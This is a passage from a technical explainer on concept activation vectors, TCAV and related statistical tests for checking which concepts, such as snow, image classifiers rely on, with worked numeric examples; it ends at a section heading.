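Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures per concept, found with an image search engine. They usually used random photographs as the images without the concept, so a different random set gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, if the concept images stay fixed, the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images under mild conditions. Their experiments on images, tables and text agreed with this result. Going from 100 random photographs to 1,000 therefore cuts the typical deviation to about a third.

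Pictures of the concept are harder to get than random photographs. Broden, a widely used collection of labeled concept images, has about 50 per concept on average. Adding random photographs makes the vector more stable but does not make up for a poor set of concept pictures, because the vector's direction still depends on them. If they all show ski slopes, the vector will represent ski slopes instead of the intended concept.

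The negative set affects what the vector means as well as how stable it is. Snow pictures differ from random photographs in whiteness, open sky and winter clothing, and a probe can use all of these. Kim and colleagues narrow the comparison with a relative vector, whose negative set contains pictures of related concepts, such as dots and mesh when the concept is stripes. For snow, the engineer could use pictures of pale beaches, salt flats and white walls.

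A bad negative set can make concept vectors hard to interpret. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise melanoma and made vectors for the signs that dermatologists look for, using 70 images per concept. With random images as negatives, the vectors' accuracy was only 50–65%. With images that experts had labeled as lacking the sign, it rose to 60–75%. But the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often the most similar to each other, probably because they shared a negative set. Nicolson and colleagues decided they could not interpret either set of vectors.

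*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the second-to-last layer is the usual choice for measuring a concept, because later layers capture more abstract concepts. Kim and colleagues found that probes for colours were accurate in every layer, while probes for objects became more accurate in later ones. However, choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy is risky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers where small steps along a "dog" vector did not particularly favour the network's dog-breed classes, and they suspect that the vectors there measured something other than dogs.

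Concept photographs need not come from the classifier's training data, but the vector may depend on their source. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept could have a low cosine similarity when they were made from different collections. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Holiday pictures of ski slopes and dashboard pictures of slushy roads could well give two different "snow" vectors. Testing each probe on the other's photographs would show how much the probes differ in practice.

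### High accuracy from the wrong property

In the two-number embedding described earlier, the first number might rise with snow and the second with the whiteness of the background. The vector's direction, (0.6, 0.8), would then give whiteness more weight than snow. A dog in front of a white studio wall, at (0, 4), gets a distance of 1.2, so the probe labels it snowy. A dog in grey slush at dusk, at (3, 0), gets −0.2 and is labelled snowless. Such pictures are rare in most collections, so the probe could still have high held-out accuracy despite having the same fault that the engineer suspects in the classifier.

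Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how common this is in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe and ran it on more images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They then trained a new probe to separate these 50 false alarms from the original negative images. The new "horse" probe, for example, was trained without any image labeled as showing a horse. These deliberately misaligned probes still recognised the real objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

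The ordinary and misaligned vectors for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for a sink and a toilet, which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations.

The 0.62 probably overstates the problem. The two probes share their negative images, which seemed to make vectors more alike in the melanoma study. The false alarms also came from the ordinary probe, so its direction influenced the new one. And a false alarm for "dog" may show a cat, which shares features such as fur and ears with a dog.

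Changing the images gives more direct evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut out each object, pasted it onto a random background and measured what they call hard accuracy, the probe's accuracy on these new images. For ordinary probes, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The unnatural look of the pasted images may explain some of the drop, but accuracy should have fallen less if the probes had been detecting the object itself.

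The segmentation score measures where the evidence for a concept comes from. The probed layer keeps a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers, so the probe's score can be split into one contribution per position. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the object's outline, and it was 0.16 for ordinary probes. The objects could be as small as 1% of the picture, so a score near 1 was unlikely, but the score is useful for comparing methods on the same images.

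They used these metrics to compare several ways of making a vector. One takes the difference between the average embedding with the concept and the average without it. Another trains the probe to match the object's outline position by position. They also combined the ordinary and outline methods, either by averaging the two vectors or by training on both goals at once. Each method had a pooled version, which adds up the numbers over all positions before training so that the vector cannot depend on where the object is. The table shows results without pooling before each slash and with pooling after it.

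| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 83% / 85% | 55% / 57% | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| Difference of averages | 80% / 82% | 54% / 54% | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Trained on outlines | 63% / 73% | 59% / 61% | 0.23 / 0.23 |
| Average of ordinary and outline vectors | 83% / 85% | 57% / 59% | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Trained on both goals | 82% / 82% | 54% / 55% | 0.15 / 0.15 |

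Pooling requires nothing extra and improves results slightly in almost every case. Averaging the ordinary and outline vectors improves them a little more, but even the best hard accuracy is only 11 points above guessing. Outlines are useless for a concept such as blur, which has no outline.

A third metric, augmentation robustness, measures how little of the embedding's change lies along the concept vector v when the picture is altered in an irrelevant way. If Δz is the change in the embedding, the score is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖, with v scaled to length 1. When the background was replaced, ordinary probes scored 0.94 and outline probes 0.99. A random vector would also score close to 1, because almost any two directions are nearly at right angles in a space of many thousand dimensions, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

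Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose subtracting the misaligned vector. If v is the ordinary vector and u the misaligned one, both of length 1, the corrected vector is v − (u · v)u. For "car", the corrected vector responded much less to vegetation and stretches of road than the uncorrected one. They suggest that adding false alarms to the negative images and training again may work better. This would suit the engineer, who can look at the false alarms and remove any that do show snow. She should then avoid using the difference of averages to find the vector, because a few counterexamples hardly change an average. In their tests, that method worked well with few images but did not improve with more.

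The vectors did capture something of the concept. In the main layer used, small steps along the "dog" vector raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. But the vectors mix the concept with its usual surroundings, and the engineer can't tell from accuracy how much of each they contain.

### Other layers, related concepts and position

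Even a vector that passes these tests applies to only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues call vectors in two layers consistent if, for every image, adding one in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in the later layer. They proved that if the embedding's numbers can take any value, vectors cannot be consistent across a ReLU, a common step that sets negative numbers to zero.

The choice of layer can reverse the conclusion about a concept's influence. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, moving along the vector for "cross" seemed to raise a class's output in one layer and lower it in the next, although the probes in both layers were over 93% accurate. The paper measures how often layers disagree with a score from 0, where they split evenly on the direction of the influence, to 1, where they all agree. The average for ordinary photographs was 0.87, but 14% of the scores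 were 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The paper recommends making vectors in several layers.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead aligns the vectors from different layers and fuses them into one, which makes the results vary less. I would still look at the separate vectors first, because if they all measure white backgrounds, the fused vector will too.

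A vector can also be **entangled**, meaning it measures a second concept along with the one it is named for. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of their synthetic images. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

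In the version where only triangles could be red, moving along the "red" vector raised the output for "striped triangles", a class whose definition does not mention colour. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that the network used red, because it made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This is not conclusive, because red could have raised the output slightly without changing any answer. Either way, the engineer could not have separated the effect of "red" from that of "triangle". To check for this problem, an engineer can compute the cosine similarities between the vectors of related concepts and look for pairs that are more alike than they should be.

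*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes to remedy this by turning the finished vectors so that they are closer to right angles with each other. This could go too far for snow. Because snow is usually white, removing everything that the "snow" vector shares with "white" would also remove some of what the vector captures about snow.

A concept vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the images. When the concept images showed stripes only on the left, Nicolson and colleagues got a vector for stripes on the left. To check for this, they plot the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each grid position. An even map indicates that the vector doesn't depend on position. In the melanoma network, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the concept images raised the probe's accuracy but hardly changed the map. The check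 needs a layer with a grid, so it can't be used on the 512-number layer of ResNet-18, where the network has already averaged over positions.

### Concepts that nearly always occur together

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) measured how strong a correlation between concepts has to be before it causes problems, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*. They studied the part of bottleneck models that recognises concepts, which meant training whole networks. A probe on a fixed embedding is simpler, but it learns from the same kind of labelled images and can exploit the same correlations.

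They trained networks on generated images of 3D shapes, varying how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat facets) appeared together. They then tested the networks on images where the two shapes appeared independently. Accuracy on the torus was unaffected, but accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at weaker correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The networks had apparently learned the torus, the easier shape, and used it to predict both.

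Correlation between two concepts could also lower accuracy on a third. When cubes and cones always appeared together, accuracy on cylinders fell to 81%, perhaps because the network no longer learned features that cubes and cylinders share. Training a separate network for each concept mostly prevented this.

Two checks revealed the problem with the icosphere, which, like the snow rule, did not show up on an ordinary test set. The first compares accuracy on images where both concepts are present or both are absent with accuracy on images that contain only one of them. The second removes the concept from the picture to see whether the prediction changes. In a network trained on birds, some predictions about the bill stayed confident even after the whole head was removed.

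At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two concepts raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. The engineer can do the same with a probe by giving extra weight to pictures of white walls and grey slush, if she has some.

### Checking a snow vector

Suppose that the engineer's "snow" vector in fact measures white background. These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most laborious:

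1. Measure accuracy on held-out photographs. Low accuracy reveals a layer where a flat boundary cannot separate snow from no snow. The white-background vector passes, because most of the snow is white and most of the other backgrounds are not.
2. Train the probe again with several random negative sets and compare the vectors. Low cosine similarities reveal that there are too few negative images. The faulty vector passes again, since the snow pictures are the same each time.
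3. Sort new photographs by signed distance and look at the top, middle and bottom of the list. This can reveal a misnamed concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first. White studio walls near the top would expose the faulty vector, but only if the collection contains some.
4. Collect photographs of all four combinations of snow and white background, and compute accuracy for each. This reveals reliance on a correlated concept. The faulty vector fails on white walls and grey slush.
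5. Compare the vector with vectors for "white", "sky" and "outdoors". This reveals entanglement. Some similarity to "white" is normal, but a cosine near 1 is not.
6. In a layer with a grid, map the contributions to the score and the length of the vector at each position. The contributions reveal evidence from outside the snow, such as a white wall or an overcast sky. The lengths reveal a vector that measures snow only in the lower half of the picture.
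7. Repeat the work in neighbouring layers and with snow photographs from another source. Disagreement reveals a vector that is specific to one layer or one collection. Pictures of slushy city streets would give a vector quite unlike the faulty one.

If the vector fails the fourth check, the engineer adds white walls to the negative images and grey snow to the positive ones, retrains the probe, and starts over with new test photographs.

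## Testing whether a class prediction depends on a concept

A snow vector can pass those checks and still be irrelevant to the classifier's answers, because the top part of the network may not use all the information in the embedding. The engineer can test whether the dog output depends on snow by moving a dog's embedding slightly along the snow vector and checking whether the dog logit rises. Kim and colleagues developed this idea into a test for whole classes, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

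### The TCAV score

Let h(a) be the dog logit that the top part computes from an embedding a, and let v be the snow vector, scaled to length 1. For an image x, the sensitivity to snow is the directional derivative

S(x) = [h(b(x) + εv) − h(b(x))] / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

This equals ∇h · v, where the gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each number of the embedding.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the snow vector was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the dog logit is h = 2a₁ − 0.5a₂², so its gradient is (2, −a₂). For the kitchen dog at (1, 1), S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more snow raises the dog logit. For the dog in the snowy field at (4, 2), S = 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.4, so a little more snow lowers it.

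The **TCAV score** is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 41 of 50 dog photographs, the score is 0.82. Images are assigned to a class by their true label, so the 50 include dogs that the classifier got wrong.

The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 4. A score of 1 can come from effects too small to change any answer. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes of the derivatives instead. The score also uses only one logit at a time. If a step along the snow vector adds 0.4 to the dog logit and 0.9 to the cat logit, the step counts in favour of "dog" even though it makes "dog" less likely relative to "cat".

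### Why more runs make the result look stronger

Because any set of photographs produces a vector, Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They train the vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures but a different set of random photographs each time. Each run gives a TCAV score. A two-sided t-test compares the average score with 0.5, and a Bonferroni correction halves the p-value threshold.

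The reason for choosing 0.5 is that the scores of random vectors average 0.5 if a random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every derivative, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3 (leaving aside derivatives of exactly zero). A single random vector can still score 0.9 or 0.1.

The 500 runs are not 500 random directions, however, because they share their concept pictures. Suppose someone puts 50 unrelated photographs in the snow folder by mistake. The vectors will still point in broadly similar directions, and their scores may cluster around 0.53. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-test gives the following results:

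| Runs | Standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.037 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.009 | 3.4 | 0.0009 |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 10.6 | far below 0.0001 |

The network, the 50 photographs and the dogs are the same in every row. More runs only give a more precise estimate of the average over random sets. That average is almost never exactly 0.5, even for a meaningless concept, so with enough runs nearly every concept becomes statistically significant.

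A later version of the test compares the concept's scores with those of random concept vectors, each made from two sets of random photographs. Nicolson and colleagues made 30 vectors per concept and used Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, with a significance threshold of 0.01. This version uses a measured average instead of the assumed 0.5, but it still compares averages. Suppose the snow vectors average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the random vectors' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 30 of each, t is about 3.6 and p about 0.001. Yet a score of 0.70 would not be unusual for a random vector, since 60% of them score at least that far from 0.5.

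### The last layer before the output

TCAV breaks down in the layer that engineers most often use for concepts. In the second-to-last layer of a network like ResNet-18, the dog logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, h(a) = w · a + c. The gradient of this sum is w, whatever the image, so

S(x) = w · v for every image x.

If w · v is positive, the derivative is positive for every dog photograph and the score is 1. Otherwise the score is 0. The number of photographs doesn't affect the result.

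The average over 500 runs can still be 0.98, but that only means 490 of the 500 vectors had a positive w · v. The average measures how stable the vector is, not the share of dogs that snow affects. Nicolson and colleagues therefore do not use TCAV in any layer followed only by linear steps. This also rules out the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Its embedding is still a grid, but only averaging and a weighted sum follow it.

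The value w · v still measures how much the dog logit changes for each unit of movement along the snow vector. Subtracting the corresponding value for the cat logit shows whether snow favours "dog" over "cat", and by how much.

Scores also tend towards 0 or 1 in layers closer to the output, because fewer nonlinear steps remain. Scores of 0.95 in a late layer and 0.70 in an early one are therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the concept more in the late layer.

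### TCAV on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues' best evidence for the score comes from an experiment in which they could measure a network's reliance on a concept without using the score. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture. In one training set, the word always matched the class. In the others, they replaced some of the correct words with random ones.

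They then measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do worse on these than one that had learned what the objects look like. The networks recognised cabs without captions however reliable the training captions had been, and the TCAV score for the "cab image" concept was high in all of them. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept were higher when the training captions had been less reliable. This is a real but small test of TCAV, because the score could have disagreed with the accuracy in either class.

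They also showed heat maps from two of these networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption had been to each network. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not see any TCAV scores, so this result is evidence against heat maps but doesn't show that people would do better with TCAV.

Kim and colleagues also tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of their hypotheses were common sense, such as that red matters for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Others concerned suspected biases, and the tests found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron" and a race concept to "ping-pong ball". Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the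 other concepts they tried did. This agreed with earlier work in which an image generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

Nobody had an independent measure of what these networks relied on, so the results mostly show that TCAV matches people's expectations. The race concept's score was higher in layers closer to the output, which could partly be because scores generally drift towards 0 or 1 in those layers.

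The medical case comes closest to explaining errors. The network used photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade had a relatively high score. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less importance for grade 1.

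A high aneurysm score for grade 1 means that a step towards aneurysms raises the grade-1 output, which taken alone makes the correct answer more likely. The score therefore does not show that aneurysms cause the error. They may well do so, but only if they raise the grade-2 output even more. An engineer could check this by taking the mild cases that the network graded as 2 and computing the derivative of the grade-2 logit minus the grade-1 logit along the aneurysm direction.

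### Larger steps and shuffled labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, changed both the score and the significance test, and called the result RCAV. Instead of a derivative, they take a step of fixed length α along the concept vector and record how the probability p of the class changes:

s(x) = p(b(x) + αv) − p(b(x)).

The size of the step can determine whether the logit rises or falls. If the kitchen dog moves a distance t along the snow vector, its dog logit becomes 1.5 + 0.4t − 0.32t². A step of 1 raises the logit by 0.08, but a step of 2 lowers it by 0.48, even though the derivative at the starting point is positive. Pfau and colleagues used α = 10. For other networks, they suggest a step that changes probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1.

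They tested how well s(x) predicts the effect of a real change to an image. In a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, they increased the contrast of cancerous tissue and left the healthy tissue alone, so that a network could learn contrast as a sign of cancer. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. In an early layer, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time and TCAV's derivative 45%, where guessing gives 50%. In three later layers, the derivative reached 68–70% and RCAV 83–91%. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, RCAV reached only 64%, compared with 53% for the derivative, because most layers did not encode the textures along one consistent direction.

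The RCAV score for a class is the share of images for which s(x) is not negative, minus 0.5. To test it, Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels. For the concept "striped", they keep the same texture pictures but randomly reassign which ones count as striped, then train a new vector and compute its score. They repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as the real one. If the real score is 0.32 and 140 of the 500 shuffled vectors score at least 0.32 or at most −0.32, p is 0.28.

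More shuffles make this p-value more precise, but don't push it towards zero. With 5,000 shuffles, about 1,400 shuffled vectors would match the concept, and p would still be about 0.28. A strict threshold does require more shuffles, since N shuffles cannot establish a p-value much below 1/N. An engineer who tests 168 concepts with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0003 needs more than 3,000 shuffles for each. She can save time by stopping a test once the concept is certain to fail. With 500 planned shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, that happens as soon as 26 shuffled vectors match it.

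To see how often the tests flag irrelevant concepts, Pfau and colleagues tested GoogLeNet's "great white shark" class with texture concepts that seemed unrelated to it. They counted every result with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a false positive, so their count is a worst case.

| Significance test | With TCAV's derivative | With RCAV's finite step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Comparison with random directions | 80% | 40% |
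| Comparison with shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

The t-test fails with either score, as expected from the argument about repeated runs. Pfau and colleagues explain that the test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless vectors vary and wrongly assumes that these scores follow a bell curve. Random directions are a weaker benchmark than shuffled labels, probably because vectors trained on real embeddings, even with shuffled labels, lie along directions in which embeddings differ, and the network responds more to those directions. After a Bonferroni correction, RCAV's rate fell to 0%, while the original TCAV procedure's rate stayed at 100%.

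The percentages shouldn't be taken too literally. All six are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on 15 tests, perhaps three textures in five layers. In that case, 13% would be two tests out of 15, and a sound test at the 0.05 level would give two or more significant results by chance about one time in six.

More seriously, nobody knows whether these findings were false. Stripes are evidence for zebras and tigers, so a network could reasonably lower its shark output when it detects them. Both tests are two-sided, so they would report such an effect. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth for this pair. They mention an untrained network as an alternative, since it cannot have learned any concept, but concept vectors in untrained networks are often less accurate, so a low error rate there might not carry over to trained networks. The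 table is good evidence that the choice of test can determine the result, but weaker evidence about the true error rate of any one test.

### Testing by betting

An engineer who checks her p-value after every 50 new photographs and stops once it drops below 0.05 will get false findings much more often than one time in 20. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, offer tests that remain valid under this kind of repeated checking. They measure the amount of snow in an image as the dot product of its embedding and the snow vector, and define three hypotheses that the engineer can try to reject:

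- **Global:** across all photographs, the dog output is independent of the amount of snow.
- **Global conditional:** the dog output is independent of the amount of snow once the amounts of the other listed concepts are known. For example, "stick" may be related to the dog output overall but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Local conditional:** for one photograph, fixing snow at its observed amount, in addition to some other concepts, does not change the distribution of the dog output.

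The engineer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis in rounds. Each round multiplies her wealth by 1 + fκ, where f is the fraction she bets and κ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. The test defines the payoff so that it averages zero if the hypothesis is true, in which case the chance of her wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 0.05 level as soon as her wealth reaches 20. If she bets half her wealth each time and the payoff is always 0.6, her wealth grows by 30% a round and passes 20 in the twelfth.

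For the global test, each round takes two photographs and swaps their amounts of snow. If snow and the dog output are unrelated, the swapped pairs of snow amount and dog output are as plausible as the real ones. A function fitted to the earlier rounds scores each pair's plausibility, and the engineer wins if the real pairs score higher. The conditional test replaces the real amount of snow with one drawn from its estimated distribution given the other concepts. The local test draws two sets of embeddings. For example, one set matches the photograph in both snow and indoor setting, and the other matches it only in indoor setting. The top part of the network then computes the dog output for each set.

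Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly they reach the threshold, because concepts with a strong effect tend to need fewer rounds. Testing several concepts raises the thresholds, to limit the expected share of false findings. With 20 concepts, the first must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133.

The tests were checked on a ResNet-18 that counted coloured digits in generated images, where it was known which counts were related. The global test found unrelated digits important no more often than the chosen significance level allowed. The conditional test was less reliable. With one version of its plausibility function, it almost never found any digit important, and with only 100 images, it ranked an unrelated digit above a related one.

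On real photographs, they had to judge success by whether the tests ranked attributes an animal has above those it lacks. For each of ten animal species, they tested ten attributes the species has and ten it lacks, using eight models that take images and text. When the ten highest-ranked attributes were counted as important, the global test had an F1 score of 0.65 and the conditional test 0.57. These scores are an imperfect measure of the tests, because a model may not use an attribute that is present, and the absence of an attribute can also matter, as the absence of stripes does for a horse.

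The global test can also detect statistical dependence between an output and a concept that the network does not rely on, which is a weakness for an engineer interested in reliance. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their ears alone, and most snowy photographs show dogs. Its dog output will be higher on snowy photographs, and the test will correctly find that the output and snow are not independent, even though adding snow to a picture would not change the output. Conditioning on ears solves this only if "ears" is on the list of concepts and its vector represents ears well. Using only photographs of dogs also helps, for the same reason it helped when screening errors.

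Teneggi and Sulam show that this can happen even in the simplest network. With a linear output, w · v can be zero, so moving along the snow vector doesn't change the logit, even though the logit and the amount of snow still vary together across photographs. TCAV and RCAV change the embedding, so they come closer to testing reliance on the concept. The betting tests control errors better, but they test for association.

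*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies another approach from statistics, hierarchical testing, to concepts. Hierarchical tests generally start with a group of variables and examine its members only if the group as a whole shows an effect. For example, an engineer might first test "weather", then test snow, rain and fog only if weather affects the prediction. This suits correlated concepts such as snow and grey sky, because the data may show clearly that weather matters but not which of the two is responsible.

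### From a class to one photograph

If the snow vector passes a shuffled-label test for the class "dog", the engineer has evidence that moving along it in this layer changes the dog output more consistently than moving along vectors from arbitrary splits of the same pictures. This is an effect of snow only if the vector represents snow. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, found that the sky seemed important to their "building" probe, so a significant result for "building" could be due to sky.

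In Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma network, the scores for medical signs looked convincing, even though the researchers had decided that they could not interpret the vectors for those signs. Scores for irregular or atypical signs were high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and scores for many of the signs agreed across layers. For rulers, which doctors often place next to a lesion, two layers gave opposite results, so the researchers drew no conclusion.

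Even a sound result for the class may not apply to the image the engineer wants to explain. A score of 0.82 means that the derivative is not positive for 9 of the 50 dogs. If the classifier got ten dogs wrong, all nine could be among them, and snow would explain at most one of the errors. She can check this by computing the score separately for the misclassified dogs, in a layer where the derivative varies between images.

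The kitchen dog's derivative is positive, at 0.4, but adding snow cannot change its prediction from "cat" to "dog" if the cat logit stays at 3. The dog logit starts at 1.5, so it would have to rise by 1.5 to match the cat logit. Along the snow vector, it follows 1.5 + 0.4t − 0.32t², which peaks at 1.625 when t is about 0.6, a rise of only 0.125.

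## Explaining a single misclassified image

Snow alone could not correct the misclassification of the kitchen dog in that example, but several concepts together might. Abid and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such a combination. Given one misclassified image and its correct label, it returns a conceptual counterfactual, which specifies how much of each concept to add or remove.

Abid and colleagues' slides include a zebra that a classifier called an African crocodile. The concept "field" scored 0.43 and "water" scored −0.79, so more field and less water would have helped the classifier recognize the zebra. This is plausible because crocodiles usually lie in or near water. Abid and colleagues suggest training on zebras in more varied surroundings or handling backgrounds more carefully in preprocessing.

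### The search

The program uses a **concept bank**, a set of concepts, each with a vector. Abid and colleagues trained a linear probe for each concept on the 512-number layer of ResNet-18. They kept the 168 of 170 concepts whose probes were at least 70% accurate on held-out pictures, dropping "mouse" and "awning". For concept i, let cᵢ be the vector scaled to length 1 and φᵢ the probe's constant. The margin, or signed distance of an image x from the probe's boundary, is dᵢ(x) = cᵢ · b(x) + φᵢ.

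A step of length 1 can be large for one concept and small for another, because pictures vary more along some concept vectors than others. The program therefore measures each concept in units of dᵢᵐᵃˣ, the largest margin among the pictures used to train its probe. For example, adding one unit of redness means adding as much redness as the reddest of those pictures had.

If wᵢ is the number of units of concept i, the changed embedding is b(x) + Σ wᵢ dᵢᵐᵃˣ cᵢ. The program looks for the weights that minimise

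−ln p + α Σ|wᵢ| + β √(Σ wᵢ²),

where p is the probability of the correct class at the changed embedding. The first term is the same penalty that trained the network, but the network now stays fixed and only the wᵢ change. The α term puts the same price on every unit of every concept, so a concept that raises p too little to cover its price ends up with a weight of zero. This keeps the explanation short. The β term discourages large changes overall. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

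The final wᵢ is the **concept score**. A positive score means adding the concept would help correct the error, and a negative score means removing it would.

### How far a concept may move

Without limits, the program could remove snow from a kitchen or add ten times as much redness as any picture contains. Abid and colleagues prevent this with validity constraints. The program may not add a concept if the margin indicates that it is already in the image, or remove one if the margin indicates that it is absent. The dividing line is normally a margin of zero, but one can also choose an offset κ, so that a concept counts as present only above κ and as absent only below −κ. Between the two, the program may add or remove the concept.

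The remaining limits follow from the margins. One unit of a concept raises its margin by dᵐᵃˣ, so after a change of w units the margin is d(x) + w dᵐᵃˣ. Keeping this at or below the largest margin in the training pictures gives the upper bound:

w ≤ (dᵐᵃˣ − d(x)) / dᵐᵃˣ.

Keeping it at or above the smallest margin, dᵐⁱⁿ, gives the lower bound:

w ≥ (dᵐⁱⁿ − d(x)) / dᵐᵃˣ.

The paper prints the lower bound with dᵐⁱⁿ in the denominator, which cannot be right. Suppose an image has a snow margin of 0.9, and the training margins run from −1.2 to 1.5. The derived bound is (−1.2 − 0.9)/1.5 = −1.4, and removing 1.4 units brings the margin down to −1.2. The printed formula gives a lower bound of −2.1/−1.2 = +1.75. Snow is already present, so the upper bound is 0, and no weight can satisfy both. Reversing the sign would not fix the formula, because removing 1.75 units would take the margin to about −1.7,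 below anything in the training pictures. Abid and colleagues report many negative scores, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula, not their program.

### A worked example

In a simpler classifier with two classes, the dog logit minus the cat logit is 2b₁ + 0.5b₂ − 1.5. The kitchen dog now has the embedding (0.1, 0.2), so the difference is 0.2 + 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.2 and the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 0.23.

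The snow vector is (1, 0) with a constant of −0.5. The photograph's snow margin is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so snow is absent and the program may only add it. The largest margin among the snow pictures is 1.5. One unit of snow therefore adds 1.5 to b₁ and 3 to the lead, and the program can add at most (1.5 + 0.4)/1.5, or about 1.27, units.

| Units of snow added | Embedding | Lead of "dog" | Probability of "dog" | Total to be minimised |
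|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 0.2) | −1.2 | 0.23 | 1.46 |
| 0.4 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1.27 | (2.0, 0.2) | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

The program finds the weight by gradient descent, starting from zero. At zero, extra snow lowers the first term at a rate of 3 × (1 − 0.23), or about 2.3 per unit. With a step size of 0.01, the first step sets the snow weight to 0.023. Each later step also carries over 90% of the previous movement, which speeds up the descent. After every step, the program clamps the weights, moving any that crossed a bound back to that bound.

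Adding more than 0.4 units of snow corrects the error, but the descent continues past that point. Even at 1.27 units, more snow would lower the first term at a rate of 0.21 and raise the other two terms at a rate of only 0.11, so the weight reaches its upper bound and stays there. Without the bound, it would have continued to about 1.49. For the descent to stop at 0.6, α would have to be about 1.05, roughly ten times the value that Abid and colleagues used.

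The program balances the size of the change against the classifier's confidence rather than finding the smallest change that corrects the error, and here it makes a change three times larger than necessary. A score that has reached its bound depends only on how much of the concept the image already had, compared with the training pictures, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the concept affects the prediction.

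A second concept shows how the program shortens the list. Let "grass" have the vector (0, 1), a constant of −0.5 and a largest margin of 1.5. Grass is also absent, and adding one unit of it would increase the lead by 0.75. With snow at its bound, extra grass lowers the first term at a rate of 0.05 but raises the other terms at a rate of 0.1. The descent therefore pushes the grass weight down, and the clamp holds it at zero because the program may not remove absent grass. The explanation includes only snow even though this classifier also responds to grass, so a score of zero is not evidence that the classifier ignores a concept.

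### Twenty planted correlations

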